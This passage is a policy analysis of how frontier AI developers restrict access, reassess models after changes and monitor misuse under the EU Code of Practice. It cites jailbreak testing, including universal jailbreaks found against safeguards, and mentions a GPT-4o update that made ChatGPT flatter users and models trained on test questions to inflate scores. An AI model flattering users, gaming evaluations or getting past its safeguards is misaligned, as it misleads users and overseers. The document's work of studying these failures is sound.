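> We accept the cyber risk because the model solves fewer than 50% of our eight-hour challenges and our filter stops at least 95% of the attack requests in a monthly test. This justification fails if any tester, inside or outside the company, finds that the model solves 50% or more of the challenges, or if the filter stops fewer than 95% of the requests in any monthly test. The head of safety must then restrict access or complete a new assessment within five working days.

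The AI Office could ask for the monthly results and compare them with the condition. It could also object that 95% is too low, which it couldn't do if the developer had promised only "robust" filters. The Code doesn't require a named person or a deadline here, but without them a developer could notice that its justification had failed and still do nothing for months.

### Choosing who gets access and by what route

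The Code asks signatories to choose safeguards that suit the way they distribute a model. One example it gives is staged access, in which a developer can limit API access to vetted users at first and widen it as monitoring results come in, or delay publishing the weights.

Developers have the most control over a model when they sell it only through their own app, because they design everything around the model and can introduce a feature to a few users at a time. xAI, for instance, reserves the option of offering different features to consumers on its mobile apps than to sophisticated businesses. The commercial drawback is that other companies can't build products on the model.

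Restricting access to vetted customers makes most sense when the same request could come from a professional or a criminal. A security tester and a burglar both want to know whether a lock opens, and only their identity and authorisation tell them apart. But vetting favours established organisations with certificates and legal departments, and a small group of careful users will find fewer of a model's faults than the public would.

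General API access brings in more revenue and a far wider range of uses, many of which the developer would not have thought to test. It also puts other companies' software between the developer and the people who use the model. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, recommends identity or eligibility checks, limits on the rate of requests, and content filters for this kind of access in its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023).

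Cloud platforms help a developer reach banks and hospitals that already keep their data there, but the developer's oversight then depends on what each platform supports. Anthropic's programme for security professionals normally requires that Anthropic staff can review automated safety flags. Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models, did not support such review in October 2026, so Anthropic limited the programme there to customers it had exempted from its data retention rule.

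Publishing the weights lets customers run a model on their own machines without sending data to anyone, and lets researchers examine it directly. It is also the only form of release that a developer can't reverse. Anyone can cheaply remove refusal training from published weights, so a model that would be too dangerous without that training may be safe enough to sell through an API but not to publish.

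### Two restricted releases in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both restricted access to hacking capabilities in 2026, but in different ways. Anthropic began by withholding a whole model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it said it did not plan to make generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, announced that the model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to eleven outside organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own systems.

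On 2 June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, many of them in fields such as power, water and healthcare. Each organisation first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) also explained that the public still had to wait because a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built.

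A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), its safeguards were meant to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biological capabilities. Vetted partners received Claude Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted. Lutkus (2026) reported in *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance* that Anthropic pulled access to both models on 12 June, citing the US government, and restored Fable 5 on 1 July.

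In October Anthropic replaced the partner list with three tiers of access, whose current terms are in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | User limit | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Identity or business verification, multi-factor login |
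| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on a system to test it, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Evidence of past security work, staff background checks, company-controlled devices |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | In-depth review in collaboration with the US government |

Within six months, access to a Mythos model had widened from about 50 organisations to individual researchers with a paid subscription. Researchers must pass an identity check and describe their security work, and Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days. They don't get everything the April partners had, because safeguards vary by tier and those partners move to the highest one.

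Anthropic refuses some applicants to its Cyber Verification Program. The October version of *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists possible reasons, including the risk that a government could force an organisation to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

OpenAI put its main restrictions on what users could ask a model to do. It started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 and later expanded it to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the three levels the programme had by May. Ordinary users got GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards, and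 verified defenders got the same model with fewer refusals. A smaller group responsible for critical infrastructure could try GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained mainly to be more permissive and did not intend to be significantly more capable.

OpenAI's approach gave many more defenders a useful tool at once. But because the public was using much the same underlying model, the approach's safety depended on the filters and refusals working from the first day. Anthropic's approach in April gave software makers time to fix flaws before others could use the model to find them, but it left most defenders without the model. In June, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools.

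### What customers receive and agree to

A company that builds on a model needs to know what it can rely on. Partnership on AI recommends that developers document a model's appropriate uses, its limitations and the steps that reduce its risks. It also recommends terms of use that prohibit harmful applications and explain how the developer will enforce the ban.

A developer can use contracts to add conditions for customers with greater access, on top of the usage policy that applies to everyone. In every tier of its security programme, Anthropic prohibits extortion, election interference, mass destruction of data and attacks that knock services offline, among other things. Approval covers work on the customer's own systems. A security firm that wants to use the model for its clients has to apply again for each service, and under the basic arrangement it may give clients only finished work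 that the firm's own staff have reviewed.

This rule on resale prevents a customer from passing its reduced safeguards on to unvetted people. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let a customer's own clients prompt the model. OpenAI, by contrast, has since June let approved security vendors build GPT-5.5 with trusted access into their products, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026).

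Anthropic's customer checks range from a passport and a live selfie to a testing firm's accreditation. The required security controls include replacing API keys at least every seven days, which limits how long a thief can use a stolen one. But customers attest to many of these controls themselves, which is weaker evidence than an inspection.

The contract should also give the developer the powers it may need later. The Code mentions changing licences or usage restrictions to reduce an unacceptable risk, but a developer would find this difficult if it had promised a customer unchanged access for three years. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access to its security programme if it sees activity that violates its policies. A developer also needs to tell customers where to report serious incidents, and the contract can require them to report. Finding out whether customers break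 the terms requires monitoring.

### What privacy options cost in later oversight

Many business customers want zero data retention, which means the developer doesn't store their requests or the model's answers. These customers may hold medical records or privileged legal documents, and each additional company that stores such data creates work and risk for them.

The developer can still filter each request as it arrives, but it can no longer review past requests. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that sophisticated attackers can divide their work among many sessions and accounts, so that each request looks harmless on its own. It adds that criminals also steal business customers' login details, and that the developer may be able to detect this only by comparing the account's traffic over time.

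Anthropic therefore introduced a minimum retention period of 30 days for logs with Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic's *Covered Models* (2026) applies it by default to its most capable models, including on cloud platforms. The requirement put off some business customers, as The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* reported, and on 1 September Anthropic announced a compromise. Customers could keep the logs in their own cloud storage, where Anthropic's automated systems would search them for signs of misuse and send any warnings to the customer. The Stack noted that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy in August.

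The compromise preserves a record but makes the customer responsible for investigating. This works well if an outsider has stolen an employee's password, but less well if the customer's management is responsible for the misuse, because no one at Anthropic has to see the warning.

Until the new system is ready, Anthropic lets eligible customers use the Fable models with no data retention. Those with an exemption can also use the security programme without retention for their internal work. Some customers may therefore have both weaker safeguards and no stored record, which would make an attack carried out slowly and in pieces hardest to detect. Anthropic can limit this risk by choosing customers carefully, and its real-time filters still apply. But a developer that grants such an exemption should account for the lost evidence in its safety margin.

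### Whether commercial pressure changes the terms

Anthropic's policy is the clearest evidence that competition can weaken a safety commitment. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level (GovAI, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*). Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer, *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

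Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic (2026) also said the new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy would make its decisions more transparent and accountable. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely believed it had broken its commitments. Anthropic may be right about the effects of pausing alone, but its argument applies just as well to any other promise that would put a developer at a disadvantage to its competitors, so outsiders have reason to trust those promises less too.

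In April 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. The clause has some logic, because withholding a capability achieves less once criminals can get it elsewhere. But if several companies adopt the same clause, one careless release could lower standards at all of them.

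The evidence on launch dates is weaker. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports from 2025 that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. OpenAI told the *Financial Times* at the time that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient, which could explain some of the reduction.

The release of Fable 5 also raises questions, because it came a week after Anthropic said the necessary safeguards had not yet been developed. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) pointed out that it also came just over a week after the company confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. The timing doesn't show that the filing influenced the release. Anthropic had said it was working as quickly as it could, and it had kept Mythos Preview off general sale for two months. A good Model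 Report would explain what changed in the week before the release, but the Code requires signatories to give the full report only to the AI Office.

Measure 4.2 has no exception for competitors' releases, so a signatory can't justify an unacceptable risk by citing a rival's release. But it can loosen its own acceptance criteria by updating its safety framework. The Code then requires it to record how and why it changed the framework and to give the AI Office the new version within five business days. Under California's SB 53, a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

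## Reassessing a model when it or its safeguards change

A developer decides to release a model based on tests of one version, but the developer can change that version within days and keep selling it under the same name.

### What can change under the same name

Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, sort these changes by where they happen. Some alter the weights, through further training, distillation or quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to make the model cheaper to run. Others alter the system around the weights:

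- the system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation
- the filters on requests and answers
- the tools and documents the model can use
- the router, which decides which of several models answers a request
- the computing time allowed for each answer

A developer's chatbot and its API can also differ, and one model can replace another in the middle of a conversation.

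Changes to the system around a model can matter as much as new weights. A model that can run code can test and correct the attack software it writes. More computing time lets it try more approaches before it answers.

Many API customers don't notice such changes because they use an alias, a name that the developer can redirect to a new snapshot. DeepSeek pointed its alias "deepseek-chat" to ten documented releases in succession over nineteen months. A customer can avoid new weights by choosing a dated snapshot where the developer offers one, but the date doesn't guarantee that the filters and system prompt stay the same. A developer has to record the whole configuration to know later what it tested.

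### How developers adjust safeguards

Safeguards change more often than weights because attackers keep finding ways around them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, describes a cycle in which companies patch new weaknesses and test their safeguards using internal teams, outside attackers and bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws. Its members test each safeguard alone to find which one failed, then test them all together because safeguards that work separately can fail in combination.

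Retraining a filter on new attacks can work quickly, but it protects less well against attacks that differ from those it was trained on. In November 2024 Alwin Peng and colleagues took a single example of each type of attack, had a model generate many variations, and trained a filter on them. The success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 for attacks similar to the examples, and by a factor of more than 15 for attacks that differed more.

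Anthropic has published some of the most detailed measurements. In January 2025, its researchers reported that new filters had cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written attacks from 86% to 4.4%. In February, 339 people tried to beat the filters in a public challenge. Four passed all eight levels, and one of them found a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards on nearly any harmful question. Anthropic paid $55,000 in prizes for flaws that its automated test had not revealed.

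The same filters increased refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic then tried to loosen them without letting more attacks through, and in January 2026 it reported a refusal rate of 0.05% for a redesigned version. On ten million ordinary requests, that is about 5,000 refusals instead of 38,000. Testers found one serious weakness in the new version in about 1,700 hours of testing.

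Developers also change how the model itself responds. In October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5, without changing its name, to better handle conversations about suicide and self-harm. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations, the share of answers that met OpenAI's standard rose from 77% to 91%.

The companies made these measurements themselves, and each chose its own test. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported in December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. But its experts needed more than seven hours to find one for biological misuse in one model, up from ten minutes in a model released six months earlier. Safeguards can therefore improve a good deal and still fail against a patient expert, so developers have to keep measuring them after release.

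### What the Code requires when something changes

The light tests that signatories run at their chosen trigger points don't have to meet the Code's standards for full evaluations, so an overnight automated test can be enough.

Under Measure 7.6, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, a signatory must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its justification for accepting the risk. The Code gives five examples of such grounds:

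1. One of the conditions that the developer listed at release has come about.
2. The model's capabilities, tendencies or access to tools and resources have changed materially, or will do so.
3. People are using the model, or building it into other software, in materially different ways.
4. A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
5. Developments elsewhere, such as much better testing methods, suggest that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate.

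A developer may therefore have to reopen its assessment of a model it hasn't changed, for instance after a near miss involving a competitor's similar model. Safeguards that have stopped working aren't on the list, but the general test covers them. A developer can remove any doubt by making a minimum level of filter performance one of its release conditions.

The deadline for updating the report depends on who caused the change. If the developer makes a deliberate change that triggers an update, it must finish a full risk assessment and the updated report before it puts the change on the market. Under the Code, a version with different safeguards is still a version of the same model, so this rule seems to cover a loosened filter. An emergency patch that only strengthens a filter can normally go live immediately because it doesn't undermine the justification.

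For changes that the developer didn't choose, such as a new attack, the Code calls only for an update within "a reasonable amount of time". The developer can't finish an assessment before an event it didn't foresee, but the Code sets no final deadline, even though people are already using the model. Developers can set their own deadline in their frameworks.

Signatories must also give the AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months. This update requires a full assessment too. There are three exceptions:

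- The model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools and resources have not changed since the last report.
- The developer will release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for every systemic risk identified.

To use the last exception, the developer must foresee no materially different way for the model to cause harm. The model's scores on light tests can exceed the reference model's by only a negligible or minor amount, and the developer must know of no other reason to expect materially more risk. The reference model must itself have passed a full assessment or have been on the market before the Code was published. This last requirement makes it harder for a developer to approve a long series of small increases by comparing each version only with the previous one.

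The signatory must also assess its safety framework within 12 months of releasing a model and every year after that, or sooner if it has grounds to think that it isn't following the framework or that the framework has become inadequate. It considers whether the framework will suit the models it expects to build and sell over the next 12 months. It also records each failure to follow the framework and the reasons for it, and draws up a plan if it might fail again.

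### A model that gains tools after three months

The imaginary model in the previous section posed an acceptable cyber risk only while it solved fewer than 50% of its developer's eight-hour hacking challenges. Suppose it solved 30% at release, and the developer now wants to let it run code and browse the web.

| Date | What happens | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 7 June 2027 | The developer releases the model and gives the AI Office its Model Report | Required by the day of release |
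| 5 July | A light test with the new tools gives a score of 46% | The framework lists new tools as a trigger point |
| 12 July to 6 August | Full evaluations give a score of 54% | The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations |
| 9 August to 3 September | The developer stops the model from downloading outside software, and new evaluations give 41%; managers approve the updated report | The developer must reduce an unacceptable risk and assess it again |
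| 6 September | The tools go live | The assessment and update are complete |
| 10 September | Last day to give the AI Office the updated report | Five business days after approval |
| 10 March 2028 | Next routine update, if the six months run from 10 September | Required for the most capable models, unless an exception applies |
| 7 June 2028 | Last day for the assessment of the framework | 12 months after release |

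The model scored below the limit on the light test but above it on the full evaluations, because testers had more time in the full evaluations to draw out what it could do with the tools. If the developer had relied on the light test, it would have launched a model that failed its own release condition. The final score of 41% is nine points below the limit. The light test was eight points too low, so the margin would barely cover another error of that size.

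If outside programmers had connected the model to similar tools in July, the developer would have had the same grounds for an update. But the tools would already have been in use, and only the "reasonable amount of time" rule would have applied.

### California's test and two company frameworks

SB 53 requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model but doesn't define the phrase. Instead, large developers must describe in their frameworks how they decide that a model is "substantially modified enough" to need a report (statute text from Counsel Stack).

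OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both its framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the Code. xAI has a similar document.

| | The Code | SB 53 | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for new work | Justification for accepting the risk materially undermined | "Substantially modified version" | Follows the Code's general test | Yearly assessment; other triggers may lead to smaller tests |
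| Routine review | Updated report every six months for the most capable models | Yearly review of the framework | Decides every six months whether to update | Full assessment at least once a year |
| Light tests | Required at chosen trigger points | Not required | "May from time to time" run them | "May" run them |

OpenAI has widened one of the Code's exceptions. Under the Code, a developer can skip the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed. OpenAI considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities "have not materially changed". It could give a model a new tool, judge the effect on its capabilities to be minor and skip an update that the Code requires. xAI assesses its models yearly, while the Code requires an update every six months for a company's most capable models unless an exception applies. Both companies committed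 to the Code's version when they signed, so a reviewer should hold them to that.

Neither framework contains a test for "substantially modified", although SB 53 requires large developers to describe one. This makes the law harder to enforce. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by launching GPT-5.3-Codex without following its own safety commitments (Fortune, 2026). Outsiders can bring such a complaint when a company has made a specific promise, but they have much less basis for one if the company modifies a model without publishing a report and has never explained which modifications would require a report.

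### What counts as a "material" change

The Code uses "material" and "materially" throughout but doesn't define them in its glossary. SB 53 also uses the word, counting the computing used for "other material modifications" towards its threshold for frontier models, as Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) traces part of the difficulty to regulators not having settled where a model ends and the system around it begins.

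Other laws depend less on the word because they ask for a plan in advance. Under the AI Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, changing a system's intended purpose is a substantial modification and requires a new conformity assessment, according to *Update Opacity* (2026), but retraining isn't a substantial modification if the provider planned for it in the original assessment. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for medical devices in the United States. The Food and Drug Administration can approve a plan for future changes along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application if they pass tests set beforehand. If a change fails, the agency recommends that the manufacturer record it and not make it.

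The Code already requires part of such a plan, because a Model Report must describe how the developer intends to develop the model over the next six months. The developer could add a score that each planned change must stay below. This would work for a new tool or a larger computing budget, but not for a use nobody expected.

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes treating a change to AI used by American government agencies as material if it significantly affects the outcomes, the reasoning behind them or the people affected. That definition suits decisions on benefits, but it might not cover a change that makes a model better at helping with a cyberattack while most people's results stay the same.

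For the Code, a better test is whether the change could alter the decision to accept the risk, since Measure 7.6 is about the justification for that decision. In the worked example, the tools raised the light-test score from 30% to 46% against a limit of 50%. That change is clearly material because it used up 16 of the 20 points of margin. The same 16-point rise would matter much less for a model that started at 5%.

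This reading still relies on limits that the developer chose. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that companies make important judgements, such as when to stop testing, without having to disclose them as decisions, and proposes a public classification of these choices. The AI Office could also define the word. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Office may issue guidance on the Code's concepts and will review the Code at least every two years.

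### How much outsiders can find out

Abraham and Bucknall's August 2026 study examined whether the public can tell when a model changes. It covered nine developers that sell API access: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. It also covered seven hosts, which run models for customers: AWS Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate.

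Their scorecard has 29 questions for developers, on topics such as version names, published change logs, retirement notices and safety evaluations, and four more for hosts. Developers averaged 16.4 out of 37 points, ranging from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. Six of the seven hosts met three of their four criteria, and Fireworks AI met two.

| What the developer makes public | Developers |
|---|---|
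| Dated or versioned model names in the API | 9 of 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| A central list showing which snapshot each alias leads to | 2 of 9 |
| Safety-relevant changes marked in the change log | 2 of 9 |
| The exact snapshot it evaluated | 1 of 9, in part |
| A way to check that the model served is the one evaluated | 0 of 9 |

In its safety document for GPT-5, OpenAI reported results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but its API offers snapshots with names such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". OpenAI didn't say in the document which snapshot produced the results. Anthropic came closest to solving this problem by naming a fixed snapshot, but some of the dangerous-capability scores it reported were the highest across several internal versions.

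Companies that host models make it harder to know what a customer is using. Azure adds a content filter that OpenAI's own API doesn't have. Only Together AI disclosed how it quantizes each model. Replicate gives every deployment a code calculated from its contents, so an evaluator can later confirm that a deployment is identical to the one they tested. Such checks are therefore technically possible, at least for hosts that hold the files.

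Abraham and Bucknall measured disclosure, so their scores don't show how often companies change models secretly. One person scored the companies, and a co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but didn't score them independently, so nobody knows how closely two raters would agree. The study also relied on public documents and ordinary API access, so a company could have given the AI Office a full list of snapshots in its Model Report and still have scored zero on these questions.

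The total score is also a poor measure of safety, because it gives credit for features such as a setting that makes answers repeatable. The individual findings are more useful. None of the nine offers a way to check which model is being served, so outsiders have to take the company's word for it. The researchers applied a strict standard here and didn't accept the version name returned by the API as proof.

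Independent testing could partly make up for this, but six of the nine developers have terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read as restricting it. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith and in the public interest.

### Testing three proposed triggers

Abraham and Bucknall would replace "material change" with three triggers, each leading to a different duty. Their numerical thresholds are only illustrations.

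A capability trigger would require a full new evaluation if a model's scores moved past a set threshold, its refusals changed significantly on a fixed set of prompts, or it gained a dangerous ability. A drift trigger would require the developer to update its documentation if the model's answers to a large set of prompts changed by more than a set amount. A component trigger would require the developer to disclose, within a fixed period, any change to a filter, a tool, the router or another part of the surrounding system.

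In the worked example, adding tools would set off the component trigger regardless of the test results. The jump in hacking scores would probably set off the capability trigger as well. This improves on the present rules because the developer couldn't avoid disclosure by deciding that the new tools were immaterial.

The GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT flatter its users would have been harder to catch. A capability trigger might have missed it because the update had done well in OpenAI's own tests. A drift trigger would have worked only if the prompts included conversations in which the flattery showed. The component trigger wouldn't have applied, because the proposal's examples of components don't include the weights. Adding every change of weights to that list would make the trigger cover updates like this one.

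Setting the thresholds would also be difficult. Anthropic found the capability levels it had set in advance "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Drift tests can also give false alarms because a model's answers vary from one run to the next. If a weekly test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, an unchanged model would have a 93% chance of triggering at least one in a year. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more small changes.

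Companies could also train their models to do well on the fixed prompts while other behaviour changed. Abraham and Bucknall suggest replacing the prompts regularly and letting qualified outsiders use secret ones, though they don't expect this to solve the problem completely. The triggers also wouldn't work well for open-weight models, which other people can alter without the developer's knowledge.

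The component trigger is the easiest to adopt because it requires no threshold, but it could produce a lot of paperwork. A developer that retrained a filter every week would have to make 52 disclosures a year, and attackers might learn from a detailed public notice which weakness the developer had just found. It would make more sense for the developer to keep a complete log for the AI Office and publish a shorter one for customers. For the other two triggers, the developer should compare each new version with the last one that had a full assessment. Otherwise, four updates that each raised a score by three points could all stay under a five-point threshold while raising it by twelve in total.

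## Monitoring use and misuse

Developers that must reassess a model when its use changes need to track how people use it. Measure 3.5 of the Code therefore requires post-market monitoring. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories must gather the information they need to judge whether a risk is still acceptable and whether the Model Report needs an update. They must also use their best efforts to collect evidence on when a future model might reach the next risk tier.

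### What a developer can find out

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of information about a released model. Integration and usage data record where companies have integrated the model, by sector, country and type of product. Application-level data record what people do with those products. Impact and incident data record harm and wider effects on society.

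The Code lists eleven example monitoring methods. Signatories must take them into account but don't have to use them all. The table matches the methods to the three kinds of information, with a separate row for two methods that test the model rather than observe its use.

| Information | Example methods in the Code |
|---|---|
| Integration and usage | Watching software repositories, known malware, public forums and social media |
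| Application-level use | User feedback; privacy-preserving logs and metadata analysis; records of broken use restrictions; monitoring of features outsiders can't see, such as hidden reasoning |
| Impacts and incidents | Anonymous reporting channels; incident forms; regular talks with affected groups; studies with outside researchers |
| The model itself | Bug bounties; community evaluations and public leaderboards |

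Only one of the eleven methods mainly covers integration, where information is already scarce. Ziosi and colleagues report that researchers often have to piece this information together from surveys, voluntary reports and public registries. A developer can get better information about its own business customers by asking each one at sign-up what it is building and for whom.

The three kinds of information are most useful together. If hospital software built on a model gives a nurse the wrong dose, the hospital's incident report may name only the software. The developer then needs its customer records to learn that the software used its model, and the logs to see what the nurse asked. Ziosi and colleagues list linking this information as an unsolved problem. The public incident databases don't help much, because reporting to them is voluntary and their records are incompatible with one another.

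How people access a model limits which monitoring methods will work. If a signatory runs its own app, the Code requires it to monitor the model there. On a cloud platform, the host may hold the logs. The developer of an open-weight model must rely on public forums, malware samples, user reports and outside research. It can try to build a hidden pattern into the model's output so that investigators can trace text back to the model, but users may be able to remove the pattern.

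Privacy limits monitoring even where the developer has every log. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles, and few expect an employee to read what they write. In December 2024, Alex Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic described Clio, a system in which a model summarises conversations, removes identifying details and groups similar ones. Analysts see a description of each group but never the conversations. Grouping makes Clio good at finding a network of spam accounts or a gradual shift such as growing emotional reliance. However, Clio drops groups that are too small, since a description of three people's conversations might identify them, so it would miss a single person planning an attack.

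### From an automated flag to a suspended account

To find individuals, developers have to examine particular accounts. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the usual sequence:

1. Automated systems scan what users write and how they behave. They include classifiers, which sort text into categories such as "threat", and hash-matching, which compares files with known illegal material.
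2. Trained staff read the flagged conversation, the messages around it and any pattern over time. They dismiss the flag, find a violation or pass the case on for closer review.
3. If the user has committed a serious enough violation, OpenAI disables the account, bans the user's other accounts and tries to stop new ones. The user can appeal.
4. Specialists investigate the few cases that suggest serious harm outside the chat. If they find an imminent and credible risk to others, OpenAI notifies the police.

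The second step exists because a classifier can't reliably distinguish a threat from a scene in a crime novel. This step depends on stored conversations, so it doesn't work for customers with zero data retention.

Suspension is also harder when the account belongs to a business. A company's API account may carry requests from 100,000 people, and suspending it over one of them would cut off the rest. The developer therefore needs the company to ban anyone who misuses the model and to attach an identifier to each person's requests, which can be a code that doesn't reveal their name.

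A banned user can go to a competitor, which is the main reason for developers to share information. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members had agreed to exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Sharing a list of banned people would raise far more privacy problems than sharing a new attack method, because someone banned by mistake could lose access to every major model at once.

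### Why most alarms about rare dangers are false

Suppose users hold 10 million conversations with a chatbot each day, and 100 of them are dangerous. The developer's detector flags 90% of the dangerous conversations and 0.1% of the harmless ones. It will flag 90 dangerous conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of the flagged conversations are dangerous.

This is the base-rate problem. When dangerous conversations are very rare, even a small error rate on harmless ones produces most of the alarms. Catching all 100 dangerous conversations would barely help, because the 10,000 false alarms would remain. For half the alarms to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 111,000 harmless conversations.

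Reviewing 10,090 alarms at five minutes each would take about 840 hours, which would require more than 100 people working full time every day. A developer can reduce the work by adding a slower, more careful automated check. Suppose this check keeps 90% of the correct alarms and 1% of the false ones.

| | Dangerous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| Flagged by the detector | 90 | about 10,000 |
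| Still flagged after the second check | 81 | about 100 |

Staff now have about 181 cases to read, nearly half of them dangerous, but the system has missed 19 dangerous conversations instead of 10. The calculation is also optimistic because it assumes that the second check works well on cases the first got wrong, whereas both might get the same case wrong, such as a realistic crime novel.

The result is very different for common misuse. If 100,000 of the 10 million conversations were attempts to write spam, the same detector would flag 90,000 of them and 9,900 harmless ones, so about 90% of its alarms would be correct. A developer could reasonably let software restrict spammers automatically and give them a quick appeal, but it shouldn't let software report people to the police for planning violence.

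### Reading the companies' misuse reports

Developers publish case studies of misuse they have stopped. In August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. In November it described a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, which it attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state. Anthropic estimated that its model had done 80 to 90% of the work. The same month, Google reported experimental malware that used its Gemini model to rewrite the malware's code to avoid detection.

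OpenAI's February 2026 report covered less technical crimes. According to Reuters' *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026), OpenAI found a dating scam aimed at Indonesian men that probably defrauded hundreds of victims a month. Other accounts posed as law firms and targeted fraud victims. OpenAI also banned a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had been organising a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi.

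OpenAI observed that such users typically combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and may use different companies' models at different stages. One developer may therefore see only a request to translate friendly messages, while another sees the fake payment page.

These reports show that certain kinds of misuse happen and give defenders details to look for, but they can't show how common the misuse is. A company can report only what it noticed and investigated, and it chooses which of those cases to publish. Careless attackers are probably overrepresented, and so are cases in which the company caught someone. An increase from ten published cases one year to twenty the next could mean that misuse doubled or that the company hired more investigators.

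For the same reason, a company that publishes many cases isn't necessarily less safe than one that publishes none. A reviewer would learn more from figures that cover all of a company's monitoring: how many accounts staff reviewed, how many they suspended for each kind of misuse, how many appeals succeeded, and how long each operation ran before anyone noticed it.

### Access for independent evaluators

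Outside testers can check some of what a developer says about its model. Under Measure 3.5, signatories must give "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators adequate free access to three things for each systemic risk:

- the most capable version on the market
- that version's chain of thought, meaning the reasoning it writes out before answering, if available
- the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, such as a "helpful-only" model that developers haven't trained to refuse harmful requests

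The last item is the most sensitive and often the most informative. Suppose a model solves 5% of a set of hacking challenges with its safeguards on and 60% with them off. The 5% figure measures how well the safeguards resisted this particular tester, while the 60% figure shows what an attacker could gain by later bypassing them.

Signatories can provide access through an API, on their own premises or on hardware they supply. They must publish their criteria for choosing evaluators, and can set stricter criteria for the less guarded versions. They don't have to provide access to a model that counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model for the risk in question.

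The European Commission's text also protects the evaluators. Signatories can use the test results only to assess and reduce systemic risk, and they can't train a model on the tests without permission. A model trained on the test questions would score well on them whether or not it had become safer.

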